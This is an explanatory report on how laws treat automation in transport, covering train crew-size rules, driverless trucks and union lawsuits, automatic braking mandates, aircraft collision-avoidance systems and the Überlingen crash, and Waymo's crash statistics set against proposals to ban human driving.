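The 2024 rule allows railways exemptions, which the 1865 Act never gave motorists. Smaller railways that already ran one-person trains may continue if they notify the agency and follow some safety rules. A large railway must submit a risk assessment and wait through a 60-day public comment period. The agency must approve the plan if it finds one person "as safe or safer than" two. Vantuono expects approval to be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to get. He may be right, since a large railway that has never run one-person trains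 has no record of its own to show that they are safe.

### Keeping a driver in the truck

Until 2026 California was the only state that prohibited large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions had long objected to them. In April its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that let companies apply to test and deploy driverless trucks of more than 10,000 pounds. On 5 August the state's branch of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, sued to have the rules struck down, calling them "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of union jobs (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*).

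Teamsters California (2026) said its suit was meant to protect the public from the dangers of driverless trucks, but its main legal claim is that the department skipped an economic study that California requires for major regulations. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, concedes in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) that this complaint may have merit. It objects that the union is asking for the old ban back instead of the missing study, and is using safety to hide an argument about jobs.

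The number of jobs at risk is unclear. R Street gives the union's figure as more than 200,000, while *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) gives it as around 400,000. R Street also points out that the first Teamsters drove horses and adapted to the motor truck by retraining, but this offers little reassurance because a motor truck still needed a driver.

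The department has issued permits despite the suit. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) names Aurora and Kodiak among the first companies allowed to test heavy trucks.

Drivers in Massachusetts stopped the state from legalising driverless taxis without a lawsuit or a vote. The governor's office had planned to legalise services such as Waymo's through a provision in an economic development bill. It dropped the provision in the spring after objections from labour groups, including the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers for companies such as Uber. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts the Boston Globe's report of these events. Because the state left its law unchanged, nobody had to publish evidence about safety or jobs.

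A September 2026 proposal in Minneapolis would require a human behind the wheel. Such a rule depends on the human being ready to take over, which is hard for someone who, unlike a train conductor, has had nothing to do for hours. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at her phone.

### The best case for safety, and the best case for jobs

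The strongest safety argument for requiring a human is that a machine may do better than people on ordinary days and still fail badly in a rare situation that its designers never imagined. A few years of good results would not reveal this weakness, so a person on board serves as a fallback. Keeping people is also easier to reverse than removing them. A railway can drop its conductors next year if they prove unnecessary, but if it drops them now and regrets it, it must recruit and train thousands of people. But if the machine is safer, more people die each year that the law delays it.

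The argument from jobs applies even if the machine is safe. A driver of 55 may lose his living so that strangers can have cheaper freight and safer roads, without anyone having asked whether he agrees. Losing his job may also shorten his life. The economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter studied long-serving men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s, and estimated that a man laid off at forty would lose a year or more of life expectancy.

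Suppose, using invented numbers, that driverless trucks would prevent 100 deaths a year in California and that each death prevented saves forty years of life. Over ten years, the trucks would save 40,000 years of life. If 40,000 drivers, a fifth of the union's lower figure, each lost one year of life after being laid off, the loss would equal the gain. The Pennsylvania layoffs were sudden and many came during a deep recession, so a gradual change would probably do much less harm. But a government that counts lives saved on the road should not assume that layoffs cause no deaths.

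Concern for jobs is a better reason to slow the switch to driverless trucks and help the drivers who lose work than to ban the trucks. Trucking companies would save the wages that drivers lost, so a state could tax some of those savings to fund pensions for older drivers and training for younger ones. It could also allow companies to replace drivers only as they retire. A ban would protect drivers' jobs, but if driverless trucks are safer, more people would die in crashes.

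Supporters of these laws often want to protect both safety and jobs, as the brakemen did when they petitioned for couplers that would save their hands. One way to tell which aim a law mainly serves is to look at what would end it. The crew rule lets a railway run one-person trains if it can show that they are as safe, so it is at least written as a safety law. A law that requires a driver regardless of the safety evidence is mainly a jobs law, and its supporters should defend it as one.

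### How such a law could be tested

A law that bans a machine also makes it harder to gather evidence that might show the law is unnecessary. An expiry date helps, because supporters must then make their case again. The 1865 Act's speed limits and its requirement for a man on foot applied to cars until 1896, although critics were calling for repeal by the 1870s. But a legislature can renew a law without reexamining it, so the law should also specify what evidence would trigger a review. The 1984 air bag rule had such a trigger, since it would have lapsed if enough states had passed strict seat belt laws. A law on driverless trucks could require a review once they had driven a stated number of miles in other states.

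Those other states are the best source of evidence. While California banned driverless trucks, companies could run them in Texas, so California could learn from crashes there. The Arizona Capitol Times's *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) reports growing tension as states write their own rules without federal ones. The lack of federal rules complicates things for companies, but it lets states compare results. To do that, they need to know how often the trucks crashed, how many miles they drove, and on what kinds of road.

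A national rule removes most of that comparison. The Federal Railroad Administration expects its two-person minimum to override state laws on crew size. Most European freight trains have only a driver, which provides some evidence, but they are seldom longer than about 750 metres. The best American evidence should come from the small railways that already run one-person trains, but the rule requires annual safety reports only from railways that needed special approval, not from those that could just notify the agency.

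The agency could use its approval process to run a trial of one-person crews. At the 2022 rate, trains would have about 27 accidents caused by human error in 20 million miles. If the rate for one-person crews were 50 percent higher, they would have about 40, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. American freight trains cover 20 million miles in less than a month, so a year's trial on about a twentieth of the traffic would probably be enough to detect it. The agency could begin with shorter trains that carry no dangerous chemicals. The trial would still provide little evidence about accidents like Lac-Mégantic, which are too rare to show up in a year.

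## Automated safety systems the law already requires

Governments have also required machines that work alongside people to catch their mistakes. Such a law has to settle what happens when the two conflict. In new European cars, the machine may warn a speeding driver but cannot make him slow down. Automatic brakes in cars and positive train control on railways act by themselves, though a driver can usually override the car's brakes. If an airliner's collision alarm signals a climb, the pilot must normally climb, even if an air traffic controller has just told her to descend.

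### Speed warnings that drivers can switch off

The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required *intelligent speed assistance* in every new car since July 2024. The system detects the speed limit using a camera that reads road signs, a digital map or both, and alerts a driver who exceeds it. The carmaker can choose a sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back or a gentle cut in power. The driver can override the last two by pressing harder on the pedal.

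Drivers can also switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car. According to the regulation's preamble, bad weather, roadworks and missing or misleading signs can all cause false warnings. The technical rules require the car to identify the limit correctly on 90 per cent of a test route, so a car that passes could still be wrong for one kilometre in ten. A false warning is only a nuisance, but if the system could enforce the limit, a car that misread a sign beside a motorway might slow to 30 km/h in fast traffic.

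Many people speed on purpose, and they are probably the most likely to use an off switch. Having to switch the system off again on every trip should discourage some of them. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly about automatic seat belts in 1983, when it said regulators had overlooked that inertia could keep people from detaching them.

The same regulation requires two systems that monitor the driver. One detects signs of drowsiness, often from the driver's steering. The other, required in all new cars since July 2026, tracks where the driver is looking. At 50 km/h or more, it warns drivers who look away from the road, for example at a phone, for about three and a half seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 50 metres in that time.

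These systems could easily have been used for surveillance, which is what American truckers dislike about electronic logs. The European regulation therefore requires the car to process the data on board, delete it immediately and give nobody else access to it. That makes the systems easier to accept, but it also prevents the police from using them to punish drivers who ignore the warnings.

### Brakes that act before the driver does

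Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If a crash looks likely, the system first warns the driver. It then applies the brakes if the driver does nothing, or adds braking force if the driver brakes too gently.

There is good evidence that automatic braking prevents crashes. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation that pools data from carmakers and the US government, matched vehicle records to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. Vehicles with automatic braking had 49 per cent fewer crashes into the vehicle in front. The reduction was 46 per cent for the 2015 to 2017 models and 52 per cent for the 2021 to 2023 models, so the systems seem to be improving. The evidence on pedestrians is weaker. MITRE found only 9 per cent fewer crashes with people outside vehicles, while the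 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had earlier estimated 25 to 27 per cent fewer crashes with pedestrians.

Most of these vehicles were built before any American law required automatic brakes. In 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 per cent of the US market promised the IIHS and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, that they would fit automatic brakes to nearly all their new vehicles. They met the target for cars and lighter trucks several years ago. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (IIHS, 2 December 2026) announced that they had met it for heavier pickups and vans too.

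The pledge was easy to keep because it required little braking. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car could pass by slowing from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the one in front. Many current systems do much better, but the pledge doesn't require them to.

Fatal crashes mostly happen at higher speeds. According to NHTSA's 2024 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, crashes in which cars and light trucks rear-ended other vehicles killed 1,798 people in 2019. Only 1 per cent of those fatal crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, and about two-thirds were on roads with a limit of 55 mph or more. The pledge also left out pedestrians, whose deaths rose from 4,302 in 2010 to 6,272 in 2019.

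### What the rule adds to the pledge

In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic braking. The resulting rule sets a performance standard that is much harder to meet than the pledge.

| | Pledge of 2016 | Rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 95 per cent of those sold by 20 carmakers | All new cars and light trucks |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow down by 5 or 10 mph in tests at 12 and 25 mph | Avoid any contact at up to 62 mph |
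| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid hitting a test dummy, by day and in the dark |
| Final deadline for large carmakers | 2026 | 2029, or 2031 if a proposed delay goes through |

The system must also brake for an imminent crash at speeds above those tested, up to 90 mph if the crash would be with another vehicle and 45 mph if it would be with a pedestrian. Tests in darkness matter because 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

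NHTSA forecast that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million. Most of the money would go on better software, and about 5 per cent of vehicles would need a second radar. If Americans buy about 16 million new vehicles a year, the cost is about $22 per vehicle. The forecast benefits are 17 to 21 times the costs, depending on the discount rate, which is almost the reverse of the ratio forecast for positive train control.

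The rule costs little largely because carmakers had already fitted the sensors under the pledge. About 90 per cent of new vehicles had some form of automatic braking by 2022, seven years before the rule's first deadline. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), the main carmakers' group, cites an IIHS estimate that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. The estimate looks low compared with MITRE's results, since Americans have about two million of these crashes a year. It probably counts only the benefit of fitting the brakes sooner than a rule could have required.

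So far the pledge has achieved more, because the rule has not yet taken effect. But there are two reasons to doubt that another pledge would achieve what the rule is meant to. When NHTSA recommended stability control and rear-view cameras to car buyers but did not require them, only about 70 per cent of vehicles had them. And brakes that detect pedestrians protect people other than the buyer, so buyers may not pay much extra for good ones.

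### The industry's objections and the proposed delay

Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule in June 2024. They complained that the agency had badly underestimated the cost and should have adopted Europe's standard, according to Fox Business' *Automakers call for 'practically impossible' automatic emergency braking rule to be reconsidered*. John Bozzella, who runs the Alliance, also argued that sudden braking would surprise the drivers behind and cause more rear-end crashes. He pointed out that only one vehicle in NHTSA's tests had met the proposed requirements, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Automaker Group Urges Congress to Backpedal on Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate*.

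The objection about cost is weak, because costs would have to be about seventeen times higher than forecast to cancel out the benefits. False braking is a more serious worry. The rule tests for it in two situations on a track, but these provide little evidence of how often a car will brake unnecessarily over years of ordinary driving.

Carmakers also wanted to give drivers an off switch. Several cited as a model a United Nations regulation that allows one if it takes at least two deliberate actions and the system comes back on at the next start. NHTSA instead banned any control whose only purpose is to turn off automatic braking. It made an exception for police vehicles, which sometimes have to force another car off the road or drive in tight formation. The system may also shut itself off when, for example, the vehicle is towing a trailer or carrying a snowplough. Car dealers cited a survey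 in which only 59 per cent of respondents were satisfied with their automatic brakes. NHTSA replied that manufacturers should fix the false alarms. That is reasonable if they can, but the agency is taking a risk, because Congress abolished the seat-belt interlock soon after drivers began complaining about it.

In November 2024 NHTSA made small changes to the rule and kept the rest. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Alliance went to court on 17 January 2025, three days before President Trump returned to office, and that the new administration had the case suspended the next month while it reviewed the rule.

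On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it odd that the Transportation Department is meanwhile speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

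The rule is technology-forcing, like the exhaust limits of 1970, so most cars cannot yet meet it. NHTSA forecasts that two model years of cars without the upgrade would mean about 720 more deaths over the life of those cars, though fewer if carmakers improve many models early. A shorter delay, limited to the high-speed and night-time tests, would lead to fewer additional deaths. NHTSA could keep the 2029 deadline for everything that current cars can already do.

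### How two aircraft choose different directions

Engineers began working on a collision alarm for aircraft after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people. Early designs raised too many false alarms near busy airports and could detect only aircraft that carried the same equipment. The *traffic alert and collision avoidance system*, or TCAS, solved the second problem by using transponders, the radios that most aircraft already used to answer ground radar. In 1986 an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress required TCAS the next year. The resulting rule covered passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats, and Congress later extended the deadline from the end of 1991 to the end of 1993.

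The FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains how TCAS works in a booklet for pilots and controllers. The system sends out a radio signal, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply, usually with their altitude. It uses a series of replies to calculate how far away another aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing. It then divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time left before the two would meet. Two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.

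At high altitude, TCAS gives a first alert about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. A voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the pilots should look for the other aircraft but not change course. At 35 seconds, the system issues an order to climb or descend, called a *resolution advisory*. It normally chooses whichever direction is predicted to leave more height between the aircraft. The pilot has five seconds to start the maneuver and should reach 1,500 feet a minute. If that isn't enough, TCAS can order a faster climb or descent, or reverse the order.

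When two aircraft both have TCAS, their systems coordinate to avoid choosing the same direction, so the pilots do not need to speak to each other. The first system to choose a climb sends a message that restricts the other to descending. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher identification number switches.

Before Congress acted, Piedmont Airlines had tried the system on ordinary flights. It flew a prototype for about 900 hours in 1982 with the display hidden from the pilots, and for about 1,200 hours in 1987 with pilots free to follow the advice. Collisions are too rare for such trials to show how many the system prevents, so the FAA also relied on millions of simulated encounters. Its safety studies found that TCAS would reduce critical near-collisions by more than 90 per cent, but would also cause a few new ones.

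### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders. One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two screens about ten feet apart. The phones and the visual collision warning on his main system were off for maintenance. A German controller who saw the danger tried three times to call him without getting through.

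The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system said "climb", and the commander replied that the controller "is guiding us down". The controller, who did not know about either order, again told the Tupolev's crew to descend. He also told them the Boeing was on their right, when it was on their left.

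Thirteen seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on a TCAS order, but by then the controller was busy at his other screen. Five seconds before impact, the Tupolev's copilot said again, "It says 'climb'". The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

Investigators concluded that both crews had followed their training. The Boeing's operator followed American guidance, which put the TCAS order first. The Tupolev's manual said that obeying the controller was most important and called TCAS an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called it a "backup" to air traffic control, which pilots could easily take to mean that the controller came first.

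The danger came from letting each crew choose between TCAS and the controller, since either alone would probably have kept the aircraft apart. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. If both had ignored it, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below.

The same thing had nearly happened in Japan in January 2001. A controller who had confused two flight numbers told a Boeing 747 to descend, and its crew kept descending after TCAS told them to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The 747 dived sharply just before their paths crossed, and nine people on board were seriously hurt. Japanese investigators recommended that pilots always follow TCAS, but they published this advice a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

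### The duty to follow the machine

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets rules for air travel, adopted clearer procedures in March 2003, which took effect on 27 November. They require pilots to follow a TCAS order immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. FlightGlobal quotes the German investigators' warning that following a TCAS order could mean breaking other binding rules, including right-of-way rules.

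The main exception is that pilots need not follow an order that would endanger their aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take priority over TCAS orders. TCAS also stops giving orders to descend below about 1,100 feet. American guidance adds a second exception for a crew that can see the other aircraft and is certain of avoiding it, though a crew that ignores an order for this reason takes responsibility for the result. This second exception is risky because at night a crew may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

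Under American rules, a controller who hears that a crew is following a TCAS instruction must not contradict that instruction. Until the manoeuvre is over, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft the normal distance from others.

This is probably the closest precedent for a law that requires a person to follow a machine's instructions over their own judgement, though a narrow one. The pilot still flies the aircraft, unlike the passenger in a driverless car. The order usually lasts less than a minute and comes only after the normal methods of keeping aircraft apart seem to have failed. If the alarm is false, the aircraft usually moves only 300 to 500 feet from its assigned height. The order also works best if the other crew obeys too, so a pilot who follows his own judgement instead puts both aircraft at risk. A car's automatic brakes cannot make the vehicle behind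 slow down too, which is one reason to let a driver override them.

Some pilots still disobey TCAS. Near Bern in June 2011, a crew followed it at first and then went back to the controller's instructions, creating a high risk of collision, according to *Final report of near-miss (Bern) June 2011*. The controller had entered one altitude into the computer and given the crew another by radio, and none of the five controllers involved noticed.

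Engineers have since adapted the system to the way pilots behave. Some pilots had responded to the order "adjust vertical speed" by climbing or descending faster when they should have done so more slowly, so a new version approved in 2008 gives the order "level off" instead. The new version is also better at detecting when one crew is flying against its order, and can then reverse the order to the crew that is obeying.

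## Whether driverless cars meet the standards of proof used before

Some philosophers think drivers should one day give up their own judgement permanently, whereas a pilot who obeys a collision alarm does so for less than a minute.

### The argument for banning human driving

In 2017 the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard published *When human beings are like drunk robots*, a paper that Monash University (2018) later sent to Australia's National Transport Commission. Their argument has roughly these steps:

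1. Everyone who drives puts other people at risk without asking them.
2. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others, especially when they could get the same benefit more safely.
3. Driverless cars will take people where they want to go with less risk to others than human drivers pose.
4. From then on, anyone who chooses to drive will endanger others needlessly, as drunk drivers do now.
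5. The law forbids drunk driving, so it should forbid human driving too.

Sparrow and Howard think it is wrong to sell driverless cars until they are safer than human drivers, and wrong for people to drive once they are, which leaves no period in which people may choose between the two.

They don't expect any government to outlaw all human driving at once, because owners keep their cars for about ten years and many are fond of them. They think a law is more likely to require that every new car drive itself, with no way for a person to take over, or to forbid people from driving a car that can drive itself. Courts might act first. If a driver switched off the automatic system and hit a pedestrian, the pedestrian could sue him for choosing to drive.

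In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) also conclude that people should not drive in ordinary traffic once driverless cars are significantly safer.

Jonathan Slotkin, an American neurosurgeon, argued in 2025 for much less than a ban on human driving. Impressed by the safety record of Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, he wanted such cars to spread faster. To justify helping them spread, a government needs evidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers in the places where they operate. To justify a ban, it also needs evidence that they can replace human drivers everywhere the ban applies, at a price people can afford. *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles* makes a similar distinction and calls such a duty "an extraordinary claim requiring extraordinary evidence".

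The third step of the argument depends on which human driver the machine must be safer than. A few young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths, so the average driver is worse than the typical one. Suppose 90 of every 100 drivers have one crash per million miles each, and the other ten have eleven. The average is two, so a machine that has 1.5 crashes over the same distance is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than 90 of every 100. Sparrow and Howard think governments should accept that trade-off because it saves lives overall. They also expect machines to become safer than even the best drivers soon after they become safer than the average one.

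### Liberty, cost and country roads

Liberals in the tradition of John Stuart Mill deny that an avoidable risk is enough to justify a ban. They accept that the state may stop people from violating each other's rights, but deny that every avoidable risk violates someone's rights. A jogger might knock somebody over, and could avoid that risk by using a treadmill. A family out for a Sunday drive endangers other people purely for pleasure, yet hardly anyone wants to prohibit it. They argue that if the Sunday drive is acceptable, so is driving to work in a car that could have driven itself.

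Müller and Gogoll reply that the risk from traffic is too large to ignore, and that people accept such risks only if they get something in return. Drivers today arguably do, since they impose about the same risk on each other. Someone who rides in a much safer car gets less in return, because they impose less risk on drivers than drivers impose on them. The Sunday drive is also a weaker example than it looks, because the family could take the same trip in a driverless car and give up only the pleasure of steering.

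That pleasure matters to people, though. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* defends a right to drive but limits it to private roads, which would protect racing and little else. UnHerd (2019) reported that a group called the Human Driving Association already had 10,000 members, although nobody was threatening to ban driving. The commentator Charles Cooke has called for a constitutional amendment to protect driving, a proposal that the R Street Institute disputes. Drivers' anger was enough to end the seat-belt interlock, and a ban on driving would be a far greater imposition on them.

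Cost and geography are more practical objections. Turner (2025), in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, argues that people have a duty to give up a harmful practice once a less harmful alternative is affordable, accessible and does the same job. Waymo sells rides in only some cities, so a farmer fifty miles from the nearest one has no alternative to driving. Turner also points out that a practice can be wrong even if it shouldn't be banned.

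Governments have cheaper ways to reduce road deaths than banning human driving, such as lower speed limits, better public transport and devices that stop a car from speeding. Voters have mostly refused the strictest of these. Sparrow and Howard expect driverless cars to be more popular than speed limiters, because a limiter restricts drivers while a driverless car frees them to do something else. That's plausible for commuters. But a government that has not tried the cheaper measures has a weak case for claiming that a ban is necessary.

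Easier travel could also mean more travel, and so more crashes. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80 per cent to cancel the benefit, which understates its case. If a driverless mile carries only 18 per cent of the usual risk, as Waymo's injury figures suggest, people who switched would have to travel more than five times as far to cause as many injuries as before.

### What Waymo has measured

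By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crashes with a *human benchmark*, the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are approximate, and are either published by Waymo or calculated from its percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
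|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Air bag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury at an intersection, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Human drivers therefore have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo. By most estimates, a driver at the American legal alcohol limit is three or four times as likely to crash as a sober one, so the comparison with drunk driving has some merit. The gap between Waymo and human drivers is also large enough that it matters less whether Waymo is compared with average or typical drivers. In the example above, a machine with 82 per cent fewer crashes than average would have 0.36 per million miles, well below the careful drivers' rate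 of one.

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The second rate is the fair comparison with a Waymo that crashes once in 100 miles. Using the first rate would make the two drivers look twice as safe as they are.

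Finally, the researchers correct for crashes that people never report. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to NHTSA, while about 32 per cent of injury crashes involving human drivers never reach the police. The correction uses a national estimate, which may be wrong for these cities. Without it, Waymo would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

San Francisco has a large influence on the overall reduction of 82 per cent. It accounts for 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, because the benchmark crash rate for human drivers is so high there. In the other four areas (Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta) the combined reduction is about 73 per cent, and in Los Angeles alone it is 65 per cent. Those are still large reductions, but a city cannot assume it would see 82 per cent.

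None of these places gets much snow, and the comparison includes no freeways and very little that resembles a country road. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, though human drivers crash more often late at night.

### Who has checked the figures

Waymo did this analysis itself. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, mostly in papers by its own staff. Anyone can download the crash list and mileage and repeat the calculation. David Zuby, the chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised the company for publishing so much and said he hoped others would follow.

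Insurance claims offer a partial check, because claimants and insurers produce them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those of other drivers. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

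The results have also been stable. An early study by Waymo's researchers, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. The latest figure, based on almost forty times the distance, is close to that. The early study found a smaller reduction, 55 per cent, in police-recorded crashes, which include minor ones.

Some criticisms remain. The comparison leaves out crashes in which a Waymo made no contact but may have caused others to collide, because police records don't count such vehicles either. Waymo cars sometimes travel empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. That can't explain much, since crashes that inflated air bags fell just as far, and air bags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The cars can also ask remote staff for advice in confusing situations, so their safety record reflects both the software and the staff.

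Figures for other companies are scarce. In a 2024 study of San Francisco, Chen and Shladover found that driverless Waymos crashed less often per mile than Uber drivers, while driverless cars from Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, crashed more often. Their samples were small, but the difference suggests that driverless cars should not be treated as one technology. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in 2024, the year after one dragged a pedestrian along a street.

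*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. Since most don't publish enough about their mileage, it compares the mix of crash types instead. The pattern is consistent with Waymo's large reductions at intersections, but a company could have the same mix as Waymo and ten times as many crashes per mile.

### Why deaths take longer to prove

Very few crashes are fatal, so a company needs far more miles to prove anything about deaths than about crashes in general. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US road death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles.

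A fleet that drives *n* miles without a death may have been lucky, so its true death rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *r* deaths a mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. So we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. By the same reasoning, the limit is 4.74/*n* after one death and 6.30/*n* after two.

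Waymo reported more than 220 million miles through March 2026 and 271 million through June, a pace of about 4 million miles a week. If it kept that pace, it had driven roughly 360 million miles by early December. The table gives the highest death rate that would be consistent with each count of deaths.

| Deaths | Upper limit per 100 million miles, at 271 million miles | Upper limit at 360 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 |
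|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 272 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 431 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 572 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 705 million |

Waymo does not publish deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for the number to mean much. But its category of serious or fatal crashes contains only about three, so few can have been fatal. At least two people had died in crashes involving its cars by the end of 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck him.

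With two deaths in 271 million miles, Waymo's true death rate could be as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles, well above the rate for human drivers. A fleet with the average human driver's rate would have had two or fewer deaths over that distance about a third of the time.

Both deaths belong in Waymo's rate, even though Waymo seems to have caused neither, because the human rate includes blameless drivers too. The comparison is still rough. The national figure counts deaths per mile, while the fair measure, as with injuries, is how often a vehicle is involved in a fatal crash. Such crashes often involve more than one vehicle, so using that measure would raise the human figure, perhaps to between 1.6 and 2. On the other hand, the national figure includes fast rural roads, which are deadlier than the city streets where Waymo mostly drives.

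Waymo has shown a large reduction in injuries on the streets it uses. Chance could explain a few percentage points of the 82 per cent, but not most of it. The direct evidence on deaths shows almost nothing yet. The indirect evidence is encouraging, because a fleet with three serious crashes instead of 58 has had far fewer crashes that could have killed someone. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with its software in a simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Independent researchers would need to repeat the simulation before lawmakers relied on it.

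The wait for direct proof depends on how low a death rate a government wants proven. If no more than two people have died, Waymo could show within about a year that its death rate is below 1.1. Showing that the rate is less than half the human one would take about 1.4 billion miles, even if the true rate is only a fifth of the human one. Waymo would reach that total in five more years at its present pace, or sooner if its fleet grows.

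### One fault in every car

These calculations assume that each mile is a separate test. That's roughly true of human drivers, because one driver falling asleep in Phoenix doesn't make another more likely to fall asleep in Atlanta. But cars that run the same software can share a fault, and a single fault that disables many of them at once is called a *common-cause failure*.

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 cars, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on any given day. An average of one car fails per day, whether the faults are independent or shared. If they are independent, more than a third of days pass without a failure, and ten failures in one day would be extremely rare. If all the cars share the same fault, they all fail together on one day in 10,000, on average, and none fails on the other days.

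A government looking at averages would find it very hard to tell a fleet with independent faults from one with a shared fault, but the two call for different precautions. A tow truck can clear the lane when one car fails on its own, whereas a shared fault can stop 10,000 cars across the city and block ambulances. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions in several parts of the city while human drivers got through slowly.

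Ordinary testing is also poor at finding a shared fault. Independent faults would show up about thirty times in the first month, but a shared fault with the same average rate would have a 69 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years. Testing more cars wouldn't help, because they would all be driving on the same days.

### The freeway suspension

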